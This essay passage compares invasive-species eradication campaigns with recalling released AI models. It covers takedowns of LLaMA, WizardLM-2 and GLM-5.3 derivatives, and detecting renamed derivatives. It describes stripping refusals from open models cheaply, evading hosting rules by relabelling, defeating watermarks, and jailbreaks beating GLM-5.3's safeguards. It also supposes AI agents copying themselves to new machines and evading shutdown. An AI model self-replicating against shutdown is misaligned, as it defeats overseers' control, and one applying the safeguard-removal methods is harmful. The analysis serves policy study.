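The campaign against the red imported fire ant used a better method than cage traps but still failed. The ant reached Mobile, Alabama, from South America around the 1930s and spread partly in the soil of nursery plants. In 1957 Congress provided $2.4 million for a joint programme with the states. According to *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972), the programme aimed at the time to control the ants and contain them within their existing range. Aircraft spread heptachlor and dieldrin, two long-lasting insecticides, until their effects on wildlife caused alarm.

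Mirex raised expectations of control. The poison was mixed with soybean oil and acted slowly enough for worker ants to carry it home to the queen. Williams recalls in *The Development of Toxic Baits* that people in the 1960s considered control "only a matter of application". Government scientists began to study whether Mirex could eradicate the species.

Mirex killed most of the fire ants on treated land, but they came back. *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* describes trials in which mirex bait spread on open land in the cooler months gave 96–100% control. Land treated in the first half of a year had fire ants again that autumn, and land treated in the second half had them by the following autumn. Their return seemed to coincide with the main mating season, when winged queens fly off to found new colonies. Williams found the same pattern with a later poison. Six weeks after treatment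 in April 1980, an index of the ant population on test plots in Florida had fallen by at least 90%, and none of the surviving colonies was raising workers. By September, there were young colonies on the plots.

The replacement model predicts these results when removal is high and there are many new arrivals. A plot of less than half a hectare surrounded by infested land receives new queens every year, whatever happened to the previous colonies. Treating more land at once slows reinfestation, according to University of Tennessee guidance, but does not stop it while untreated land remains nearby. Queens also travel on cars, trucks and trains.

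The programme never came close to treating all the infested land. Drees and Gold (2003) point out in *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* that the total of more than 56 million hectares treated over 16 years counts repeat treatments. The programme covered about 19 million hectares of land. By the early 2000s the ant occupied 128 million hectares in nine states. Mirex also turned up in wildlife and was suspected of causing cancer, and regulators cancelled its registration in the late 1970s. Officials had given up on eradicating the ant from the Southeast by the mid-1980s.

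The campaign shows that a kill rate above 95% achieves little when only part of the range can be treated, but it doesn't prove that mirex could never have worked. If treatment stops, land may have more fire ants within a year or two than it had before treatment, according to the University of Tennessee, because the bait may also have killed the native ants that competed with them. Taking down a model's official page might have a similar effect. Users who still want the model would turn to unofficial copies, some of which lack the original's safeguards, and whoever uploaded those would face less competition.

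In *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program*, Drees (2014) knew of no documented success in eradicating imported fire ants. Wylie (2016), in *Eradication of two incursions*, reports two successes in Queensland, one at Yarwun, where staff found the ants in 2006, and one at the nearby port of Gladstone, where they appeared in 2013. Both were new incursions from overseas, so there was no infested land nearby from which the ants could return. By contrast, the same species could not be removed from the American South with the methods available.

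### What happened when open models were taken down

The best-known takedowns of open models all ended with the model still in circulation. The first involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, giving the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta's takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face removed some copies, but people could still share the files directly with one another. Within weeks, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops and researchers at Stanford had trained a derivative called Alpaca. In July, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

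In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other users had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, as the licence allowed. The withdrawal was much quicker than almost any response to an invasive species, but it was still too slow, because the people who wanted the model had been waiting for it.

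In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, where it had hosted the model for nearly two years. Runway gave no public reason. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found links to images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train the model. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed it to another copy, such as a mirror on Hugging Face.

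These three cases are a biased sample because they all involved models that many people wanted, and journalists have little reason to report the deletion of a model nobody wanted. Many obscure models probably disappeared when their uploaders removed them. For those models, the growth factor and the arrivals were both close to zero.

Hugging Face's handling of GLM-5.3 is an example of selective removal. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model in August 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face in late August.

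Users soon produced "abliterated" versions, with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. In early October Hugging Face took down one by a user called Audnai, which was labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its title. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that another abliterated GLM-5.3 by Audnai was still there, under the same title without the words "for offensive cyber". Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 was also still available, and its makers said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it on writing ransomware.

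Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. Its rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But if staff judge a model's purpose by its label, an uploader can easily get around the rule by writing a more discreet label.

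In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Only one removal is known, but Hugging Face may have deleted other models without anyone reporting it, so the removal rate is unknown. The models also aren't all equally dangerous. A small model may be unable to write a working exploit even without safeguards.

A more basic problem with removing derivatives one at a time is that the original GLM-5.3 remains available, so anyone can cheaply make the deleted version again. In a 2024 paper, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and tools now automate removing it. Other researchers had already undone the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing, a result cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh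 and Jain, 2026). Deleting derivatives while the original stays up is like trapping coypus at the edge of their range while leaving those in the Broads to breed.

### How many copies and derivatives there are

Counts of derived models suggest that replacement would be a problem for any popular model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from which, and found large family trees that included derivatives of derivatives. Licences tended to become more permissive down the tree, often in breach of the parent model's terms. This matters for a recall because someone who downloads a grandchild of a restricted model may believe they are free to pass it on.

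Toh and Jain describe the same pattern a year later. Public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of relatively few originals. People download a derivative, change it and upload the result, and each round makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Some derivatives have no record of the model they came from, so a search for the original's name will miss them.

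The fullest count of downloads is in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face and 2.2 billion downloads between 2020 and 2025. The average is about 2,600 downloads per model, but very few models are near it because a small number of popular ones account for a large part of the total. Many downloads are also repeats by automated systems. Even so, a model with a million downloads could easily have tens of thousands of independent holders, and in the earlier example 10,000 holders were enough to produce ten new uploads a month.

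If most derivatives descend from a few original models, a decision about one original before its release affects a great many later models. Withdrawing the original after release does not remove its existing descendants.

A model's size limits how many people can run it more than how many can keep a copy. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. But a file of that size fits easily on a cheap external drive, so people who store a copy can start running it when the hardware gets cheaper.

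### Copies and equivalents from outside

New copies of a recalled model can arrive from other countries. A government can order developers and platforms within its reach to remove the model, but the same file may remain on a server abroad, much as ants cleared from one property may remain on the one next door. This is mostly a problem for models with published weights. A hosted model has no copies abroad unless its developer put them there or someone stole them, though users can still switch to a foreign competitor.

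On a Friday evening in June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all customers. Nolan recounts in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that by Saturday morning in Beijing, Z.ai had made its new model GLM-5.2 available to subscribers and promised to publish the weights the following week. Nolan does not think the two events were strictly connected. The American order did not apply to GLM-5.2, and Z.ai released the weights on 16 June.

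But GLM-5.2 wasn't a full replacement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. So the order did deprive users of some capability for a time. Two months later, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of the remaining gap. By the company's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, it scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was still behind at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks.

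The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview is more troubling, because Anthropic had tried to contain that model's abilities. Anthropic considered it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests showing that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. In a test on known browser vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts.

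The claim that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview seems well founded, though there is a real difference in how often the two models' exploits work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But Z.ai itself had delayed releasing the weights, saying the model was unusually capable, and CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

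If a model is recalled because of a dangerous ability, another developer can undo the recall by building a different model with the same ability. Deleting every copy of Mythos Preview in September would not have affected GLM-5.3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The cyber comparisons from 2026 suggest a shorter lag in that field.

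A recall that lasts only until a competitor catches up can still be valuable, though it does little unless people use the time to prepare. During the months when only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some commentators nevertheless see no point in trying. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments put their effort into cybersecurity instead. That follows if the aim is to keep an ability out of circulation permanently, but it undervalues delay.

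Equivalent models threaten the recall of a dangerous ability, but they matter much less when the recall is about a fault in one particular model. If a model writes code with a hidden security hole, a rival's equally able model without that fault would speed up the recall by giving users a reason to delete the faulty one.

It also helps to know whether a new find survived the removal effort or arrived separately. Queensland's programme used genetic tests to show that the fire ants at Gladstone came from the southern United States and those at Yarwun from Argentina. Without the tests, staff could not have ruled out a failure of their own treatment. Someone who finds what looks like a recalled model in use can compare its weights with the original's. If they match, the search missed a copy and a more thorough one may help, but searching could not have prevented a model that came from another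 developer's training run.

### Software that copies itself

The analysis so far assumes that people do the copying, so the growth factor depends on demand. If AI agents copied themselves to new machines, their growth factor would depend instead on how quickly they gained machines and how quickly they lost them to shutdowns.

AI agents that copy themselves might also multiply much faster than people re-upload files, so defenders would have to remove them faster. If the population doubles yearly, defenders have a year to remove half of it to stop it from growing. If it doubles weekly, they have a week, and a team that shuts down 90% of the agents once a year would see the population recover in less than a month. Defenders would need to find and stop agents automatically, or slow their growth by making computers harder to break into.

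Hardware would still limit the spread, because a large model runs on expensive machines whose owners may notice it. There is little evidence on whether agents could spread this way. AI agents did hack Hugging Face earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker mentions, but after breaking into a computer, an agent would still have to copy tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights to it, get them running and avoid notice long enough to repeat the process.

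## Finding the last animal and the last copy

An eradication campaign can remove animals quickly and keep out every new arrival but still fail because it missed a pair that could breed, and a model recall can fail because it missed a single file. Searching also gets slower and more expensive as the target becomes scarcer, and searchers who eventually find nothing still have to judge whether any are left.

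### Why the last few cost the most

Suppose a hunter searches a random 1% of an island each day and shoots every goat there. If there are 1,000 goats, the hunter shoots about ten on the first day. When only one is left, finding it takes 100 days on average. Halving the population takes nine or ten weeks, whether that means shooting 500 goats or five. Real campaigns often slow down more than this, because the surviving goats tend to have learned to hide or to live in the thickest cover.

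Removing each goat from Santiago Island in the Galápagos became much more expensive as fewer remained, according to Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011) in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*. Hunters removed 79,579 goats in four and a half years for $6.1 million. Most of the goats cost between $10 and $100 each, but the last 1,000, about 1% of the total, took a year and a half and cost $2 million, a third of the money. The final few cost more than $10,000 each.

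The effort needed to find copies of a model probably rises suddenly when the search moves from hosting platforms to private disks. A platform can calculate a short code from the contents of each file it stores and look for exact matches, which takes about the same effort whether it holds a thousand copies or one. Nobody can search a private disk without the owner's consent, a court order or a break-in, so the easy part of the search ends while most copies of a popular model are still out there.

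### The odds of finding every copy

Searchers can have a high chance of finding each copy of a model and still have almost no chance of finding them all. If they have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, and each result is independent of the others, they will miss ten on average. Their chance of finding every copy is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.995% chance of finding each one. With only ten copies, a 99% chance of finding each would give them about a 90% chance of finding all ten, which is one reason to act while a model has few holders.

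Repeated searches help a great deal if they are independent. If each search finds 90% of the remaining copies, the first leaves about 100 out of 1,000 and the second leaves about ten. After five searches, there is about a 1% chance that any copy remains.

However, searches for files are unlikely to be independent of each other. If 20 of the 1,000 copies are on disks in drawers, a scan of the internet will miss the same 20 every time. As with trap-shy animals, switching to a different method helps more than repeating the old one.

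### Goats that lead hunters to other goats

On Isabela, the largest island in the Galápagos, hunters changed methods when goats became scarce. By January 2005 too few were left for shooting from helicopters to work well, though the total shot this way reached 55,657 by May. Over the three months after January, staff released more than 700 "Judas" goats, which are captured goats fitted with radio collars. Goats like company, so a released one looks for others. Hunters follow the signal and shoot any goats they find with it. Some Judas goats were sterilised females that staff had brought into prolonged heat to make them more attractive to males.

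Carrion and colleagues report that in 465 days, staff checked the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 wild goats found with them. They shot another 1,085 that were not with a Judas goat. The last wild goat on the northern part of the island died in December 2005, though a few remained in the south. Staff left 266 Judas goats in place to help find any survivors or new arrivals.

People who use a model sometimes look for each other, although the copies themselves do not. They exchange advice on forums, ask for files and post derivatives. An investigator could join such a group, or offer a secretly marked copy and watch where it turned up. This would find users who are in contact with others and people who did not yet have the model. It would do little to find someone who downloaded the file a year ago and has told nobody.

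### The mice of Gough Island

With poison, managers can kill animals they never see, but they still have to search afterwards to learn whether it worked. In 2021 a group of conservation organisations tried to eradicate house mice from Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, where the mice eat seabird eggs, chicks and even adult birds. Helicopters spread poison bait over the island during the southern winter. The Gough Island Restoration Programme (2022) reported that one mouse appeared about three months after the team had left. Staff then caught four more in two other places. By October 2022 the population was growing quickly, according to ACAP's *Why did the mouse eradication attempt on Gough Island fail?* (2022).

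The Gough operation had broadly followed best practice. For about 15 years from 2007, nearly every attempt to eradicate mice from an island had succeeded with much the same bait. Then the attempt on Gough failed, and so did one on Midway Atoll in the Pacific in 2023. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop that tried to explain both failures. The great majority of mice had died on each island. Slugs on Gough, and cockroaches and other invertebrates on Midway, had eaten some of the bait, so some mice may not have found a lethal dose. Other mice may have preferred eating seabirds to the grain bait. The participants could not attribute either failure to a single cause.

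One reason was that nobody had collected the right data. Springer and colleagues write that many projects in the past decade or more had "planned for success" and done little monitoring, partly to save money. After an earlier attempt to eradicate rats from Henderson Island in the South Pacific failed, researchers used genetic samples to estimate how many rats had survived the poison. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* explains that a handful of survivors might mean the next attempt needs only a small change in the baiting, while hundreds would suggest that the plan was wrong.

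A developer can send an order to delete a model to every registered user in an afternoon, and most may comply. But the developer can't tell from the order who ignored it, just as poison bait doesn't show which animals survived. Confirming a deletion is also harder than confirming a death, because a user can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another at home.

### What a search that finds nothing can prove

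Biologists usually have to infer eradication from searches that find nothing. The more likely those searches were to find a remaining animal, the stronger the inference.

If 50 of 100 islands still have a rat and a search finds a rat 90% of the time when one is present, searchers will find rats on 45 islands and miss them on five. They will also find nothing on the 50 islands without rats. Five of the 55 islands where they find nothing therefore have a rat, so the chance that a rat is present after a search that finds nothing is about 9%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to about 1%.

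The starting odds matter just as much. If 99 of the 100 islands had a rat to begin with, one empty search would still leave a 91% chance that a rat was there, and it would take three to bring that down to 9%. A model with a million downloads is in a similar position. Somebody has almost certainly kept a copy, so it would take very strong evidence to show that none remain.

A search that cannot reach offline copies provides no evidence about them. If there was an even chance that someone had an offline copy before a scan of the internet, there is still an even chance afterwards, however thorough the scan. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that one copy survives, and that such a copy is equally likely to be online or offline. A perfect scan of the internet that finds nothing lowers the chance of a surviving copy from one half to one third, and repeating the scan cannot lower it further.

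These calculations depend on how effective the search is, which searchers should measure instead of guessing. Someone outside the team could hide a few dozen test copies, some renamed or compressed, and count how many the team finds. The result would probably overstate the search's effectiveness, since people trying to hide a real copy may think of better places.

### California's fruit flies

Since the early 1990s, scientists have argued about whether California has repeatedly eradicated its tropical fruit flies or has never got rid of them. State and federal agencies set traps for the flies and start an eradication project when they catch some. They declare the area free of the species once the traps have stayed empty for three fly generations. All of the several hundred projects have succeeded by this rule.

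The flies keep reappearing, though. In *The failure of success*, Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2019) count 564 announcements since 1960 that the oriental fruit fly had been eradicated somewhere in California, including some for the same city in 25 different years. They blame the rule for declaring eradication, which they consider far too easy to satisfy.

The entomologist James Carey, one of Zhao's co-authors, has long argued that some of the species live permanently in California. Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey (2013), in *From trickle to flood*, conclude that between five and nine species, and perhaps more, are established in the state, in populations so small and scattered that traps seldom catch any. Most researchers and officials disagree. According to the *Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats*, they think travellers and cargo keep bringing in new flies, which fail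 to persist because the state traps and treats for them. California has about 95,000 traps.

The defenders' case depends on how fast flies breed. In *Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years*, McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues (2017) ask whether flies could go undetected that long in a favourable climate with suitable host plants. Flies with mild weather and plenty of fruit should multiply until the traps catch them in large numbers. It is hard to see why a resident population would stay tiny for ten years, unless the repeated treatments are holding it down.

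Carey's side has two main replies. The first compares California with other places that have a suitable climate. California's ports accounted for less than 20% of the insects that inspectors intercepted in the American states at risk. If new arrivals explained California's catches, the other states together should have caught several times as many flies in the field as California did, but most had caught none. Southern Europe also intercepts many foreign fruit flies without finding new species in its orchards.

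The second reply is that catches recur in the same places. Papadopoulos and colleagues divided the state into squares 14 kilometres across. After a catch of oriental fruit flies in the Los Angeles area, the estimated chance of another in the same square was 45% within a year and 94% within ten. They also ran 999 simulations in which flies arrived at random among the squares that had ever had them. Flies were actually caught in the same squares in consecutive years more often than chance would predict.

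Neither reply settles whether the flies persisted or were reintroduced. Interceptions measure what inspectors catch, which may be a poor guide to what they miss. New arrivals, like a resident population, would also tend to turn up repeatedly in squares with more fruit trees or traps. Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that this makes their test look more conclusive than it is. Genetic studies of the Mediterranean fruit fly fit a continuous population but do not rule out repeated introductions. Carey's side has a good case that three generations of empty traps are weak evidence of absence, but its claim that the flies never left is less secure.

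California's fruit fly outbreaks in 2026 could have been repeated incursions, as officials called them, or catches from a resident population that occasionally grew large enough to detect. The state announced a quarantine for the Mexican fruit fly in San Diego County in March and had extended it several times by late September, according to Gutiérrez (2026), in *Newly renamed La Mesa Mexican fruit fly quarantine area*. Asian Journal's *California officials say invasive fruit flies are testing state defenses* (2026) reports that in August a senior state official acknowledged that resources may not be keeping up with the threat.

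The three-generation rule still has a practical use, because it lets growers sell their fruit again. A government could adopt a similar rule for a model and close a recall after, say, a year in which nobody found a new upload. That would be a reasonable way to decide when to stop spending money, but it would not justify telling the public that the model was gone.

### Seeds in the soil

Dormant seeds are the closest match in biology to stored files. Staff can usually detect them only when they germinate, so pulling up every visible plant may not eradicate the weed.

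*Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, by Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, estimates how long such seeds could prolong two Australian campaigns. By 2008, branched broomrape, a parasitic plant that attacks crops in South Australia, had turned up in 260 infestations covering 7,450 hectares. Chromolaena, a fast-growing tropical shrub, had 418 infestations covering 14,778 hectares in Queensland.

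Panetta and colleagues' model treats each infested area as active or monitored. An active area becomes monitored when staff have found no plants there for at least 12 months, and becomes active again if a plant appears. Staff can declare the area clear only when they have found nothing for longer than the seeds are thought to survive, which was 12 years for broomrape and seven for chromolaena. Panetta and colleagues used records from 1999 to 2008 to estimate the yearly rates at which areas switched from active to monitored and back, then ran the model forward.

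At the rates of progress up to 2008, eradicating broomrape would take another 62 years on average, and eradicating chromolaena another 248. Even with the best conceivable performance, eradication would take 22 and 23 years, respectively. These estimates assume that staff had already found every infestation, which is seldom true of weeds.

The two campaigns were slow for different reasons. Each year, between 41% and 85% of active broomrape infestations moved to monitored status, but about a fifth of those soon became active again as more seeds germinated. For chromolaena, only 5% to 14% moved to monitored status each year, because staff did not visit every site consistently and reached some plants after they had dropped new seed. By 2013 Australia had given up trying to eradicate either weed.

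The same model could describe an AI recall. A company or forum where investigators had found copies would count as active, then as monitored after a year without a find. A broomrape site can be declared clear after twelve years without a find because the seeds eventually die. But a file has no fixed lifespan, so no waiting period would be long enough to declare a site clear of copies.

Weed managers can sometimes force dormant seeds to germinate. Treating the soil with ethylene gas does this to witchweed, another parasite, and combined with measures to stop the plants from reproducing, it cleared one infestation in about three years. Broomrape seeds do not respond to ethylene, and there is no obvious equivalent treatment for stored files. A government could offer to pay for copies, but anyone who handed one in could keep a duplicate, and the offer might encourage people to make more.

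### Models under other names

Anyone searching for a model also has to recognise it after other people have changed and renamed it. The US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee ran into this problem while investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their *Joint Investigation Report*, published in November 2026, found that these models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and none of those products has to disclose where it came from.

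The committees' chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, and they chose three companies as illustrations, so their findings do not measure how common the use of these models is. But their explanation of why it is hard to track is convincing. Anyone can download the weights without paying the developer or signing a contract, so there may be no invoice to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees about their use of Chinese models, but neither had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

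The clearest example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the base model. Programmers use and discuss Cursor every day, but far fewer curious people would look at a derivative in a hospital's billing system or a bank's back office.

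Companies may also find it hard to say exactly which models they are running. DoorDash reported that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at a cost of at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That threshold is sensible for an audit, but a recall would also have to include experiments that cost $200. In a seven-month investigation, the committees used document requests, briefings and written answers to learn what three cooperative companies had installed. They recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help investigators find models in the products of honest companies, which may be most companies.

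### Telling a derivative's parent

Investigators who have a suspect model's weights can often tell which model it came from. Training begins with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. Further training usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative still resembles its parent. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 should be easy to match this way, because removing refusals changes a small part of a model.

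Investigators who lack the weights can compare the models' answers. Also in 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave the same prompts to a suspect and a possible parent and counted how often the two chose the same next word. They then checked whether the two agreed more often than the suspect did with unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in all, the method found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The models were small, with at most four billion weights.

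These results are good for settling a dispute about one product but not good enough for a recall. A test that finds 90% of derivatives would miss 100 out of 1,000. False alarms could be a bigger problem in a broad search, because nearly all the models searched would not be derived from the recalled one. If a platform held a million models, 1,000 of them derivatives, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

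A developer can make a model easier to identify by marking its weights before release. The developer can raise some weights and lower others very slightly in a secret pattern, then look for that pattern in a suspect file. The developer can also train the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt, which lets an investigator check for the mark by sending the prompt, without having the file. Some developers also try to build in a statistical watermark that appears in the text a model writes.

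Marks of this kind do not last well in open models. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2025 that existing text watermarks for open models did not survive common changes such as compression, further training or merging with another model. In the same year, Anshul Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten of the recent schemes they tested for proving who owns a model, while leaving the models useful. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that watermarks and similar signals are harder to sustain once the weights are public. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, co-wrote the framework, so this admission comes partly from a company that releases open-weight models.

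Even a perfect mark would help only investigators who already suspected a particular model. They need the file to compare weights, and they need to be able to query the model to compare answers or try a secret prompt. A sample of output may be enough to detect a watermark in the text, but somebody still has to come across that output and think of testing it. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing incident reports, but they acknowledge that this does not make up for the developer's loss of visibility. If a company runs a renamed derivative on its own servers for its own staff, outsiders have no file to compare and no way to query the model.

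## Authority, cost and public consent

Some eradication campaigns end while trappers or spray crews are still making progress, because a legislature cuts funding, a court intervenes or residents object. Bomford and O'Brien counted a suitable social and political setting as only a desirable condition for success, but politics or the courts stopped the work in Massachusetts, California and Italy. A model recall would depend on consent even more, since most copies of a popular open-weight model are on other people's machines.

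### The gypsy moth in Massachusetts

The spongy moth, known as the gypsy moth until American entomologists renamed it in 2022, is a European insect whose caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. Leopold Trouvelot, a French naturalist, brought some to Medford, near Boston, in about 1869 for silk experiments, and a few escaped. Burgess (1917) recounts in *Suppression of the Gipsy and Brown-Tail Moths* that Trouvelot searched the nearby trees and alerted the Department of Agriculture. Nobody found the insects, and people stopped worrying when no damage followed. About 20 years later, caterpillars swarmed into houses, and landlords in parts of the area could not find tenants.

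Massachusetts began a campaign to exterminate the moth in 1890. Over the next ten years it spent about $1.25 million on crews who scraped eggs off trees, burned infested woods and sprayed early insecticides. *The Gipsy and Brown Tail Moths in New Hampshire* (Sanderson, 1908) reports that in 1898 searchers found no moths in seven towns that had once had them. The species had reached only three towns beyond those infested in 1890. By 1899 it was so scarce that the legislature ended the campaign in 1900.

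Burgess, who ran the federal government's moth research, thought many citizens saw no need for the gypsy moth campaign because they seldom saw the moth. The state was also paying to fight a second European species, the brown-tail moth, whose hairs cause a severe rash. A 1901 law listed in DCR's *A Chronology of Government Bodies Which Managed the Commonwealth's Gypsy Moth Problem* required officials to pass the campaign's property to other agencies or auction it.

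For the next few years, control was up to towns and landowners, and some kept their trees clear while their neighbours did nothing. By 1905 the moth had spread to 120 towns, covering more than four times its earlier area, and had entered Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Maine. Massachusetts then resumed its control work. The state had never spent more than $200,000 a year in the 1890s, but in the year after work resumed, the state, towns and landowners together spent nearly $500,000, and their annual spending was still above that in 1916. New Hampshire's legislators were also reluctant to spend at first. In 1907 they halved a proposed budget of $50,000 a year, and the man directing the work called the reduced amount "wholly inadequate".

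Sanderson believed that a small yearly grant after 1900 would have prevented the spread, "though utter extermination might never have been possible". Both Sanderson and Burgess wanted public money for moth control, which gave them a reason to blame the politicians. Liebhold and Kean (2018), in *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects*, instead attribute the failure to poor tools. Scientists in the 1890s knew that female moths attract males by scent but could not make the scent artificially. Authorities in the United States and Canada have since used traps with synthetic scent, along with better insecticides, to eradicate the same moth from 109 places, and have failed in ten. Most of those populations were small and isolated.

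The legislature therefore probably ended a successful suppression programme rather than a nearly complete eradication, though ending it was still an expensive mistake. A recall might reach the same stage once a model had vanished from the main platforms. Officials would then be asking for money to find something few voters ever encountered, without being able to say how long the search would take. If they had promised only suppression, they could at least cite the low number of copies as a good reason to keep paying.

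### The apple moth in California

In early 2007 a retired entomologist found the light brown apple moth, an Australian species, in a Berkeley backyard. State officials warned that the moth could cost California billions of dollars a year, and the authorities approved nearly $100 million to eradicate it. They planned to use the Allee effect by spraying a synthetic version of the female's scent from aircraft so that males could not find mates.

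*Failure by design*, by Carey, Harder and colleagues (2022), describes the scale of the plan. Aircraft would treat about 180,000 hectares a month, nine months a year, for five to seven years. The region included the San Francisco Bay Area and had between eight and ten million residents. An emergency declaration let the state begin without an environmental review.

The first flights to spray against the light brown apple moth, over Monterey and Santa Cruz counties in 2007, led to more than 600 complaints of ill health. The complaints alone do not show that the spray made anyone ill, but the state had little evidence to reassure people. Rovella's *Court cases shut down aerial spraying* reports that courts in both counties halted the programme until the state had studied its environmental effects. On 19 June 2008 California gave up aerial spraying over urban areas and said it would release sterile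 moths instead, according to Pesticide Action Network, which welcomed the change in *Light Brown Apple Moth in California*.

The legal trouble continued, and in December 2015 an appeals court threw out the state's pesticide programme for violating environmental law. The law firm Cooley traces the ruling to a last-minute change in the programme's goal. The US Department of Agriculture lifted its quarantine on 17 December 2021, acknowledging that the moth had done less damage than expected and that growers could manage it with the methods they already used for other pests.

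Liebhold and Kean blame the failure on poor communication. In their view, better public information might have saved the programme, because residents thought the aircraft were dropping something toxic. Carey and colleagues reply that the moth was never a serious threat and that eradicating it was virtually impossible. Several of them had opposed the programme from early on, so they are hardly neutral, but the department's later reversal supports their view that the programme was not needed. A National Research Council committee had also found that the department gave no sources for its damage estimates. It is harder to say whether the spraying would have worked, because the state abandoned it so early.

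The protesters in California stopped a campaign against what turned out to be a minor pest. Opponents of a model recall might also be right, and a government would need evidence of danger that outsiders could check. But a convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability, such as attacking a power grid, might help someone to use it. The House committees that investigated Chinese models put some of their evidence in a classified annex, which the public has to take on trust.

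### Grey squirrels in Italy

Opponents can also defeat an eradication by delaying it. In 1948 someone released two pairs of American grey squirrels at Stupinigi, near Turin. Grey squirrels displace Europe's native red squirrels, and by the 1990s biologists feared that the Italian population would eventually cross the Alps. In May 1997 the National Wildlife Institute and the University of Turin began a trial removal in a park at Racconigi and quickly caught 188 squirrels.

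Animal-rights groups took the institute to court within weeks, and the institute suspended the work. An appeal court cleared its staff in July 2000. Sandro Bertolino and Piero Genovesi, two biologists who had worked on the plan, reported in 2003 that the squirrels had spread so far in the meantime that eradication was no longer practical. In 2010, Italian authorities and their partners began an EU-supported project to control grey squirrels in three regions of northern Italy, at a cost of about €2 million.

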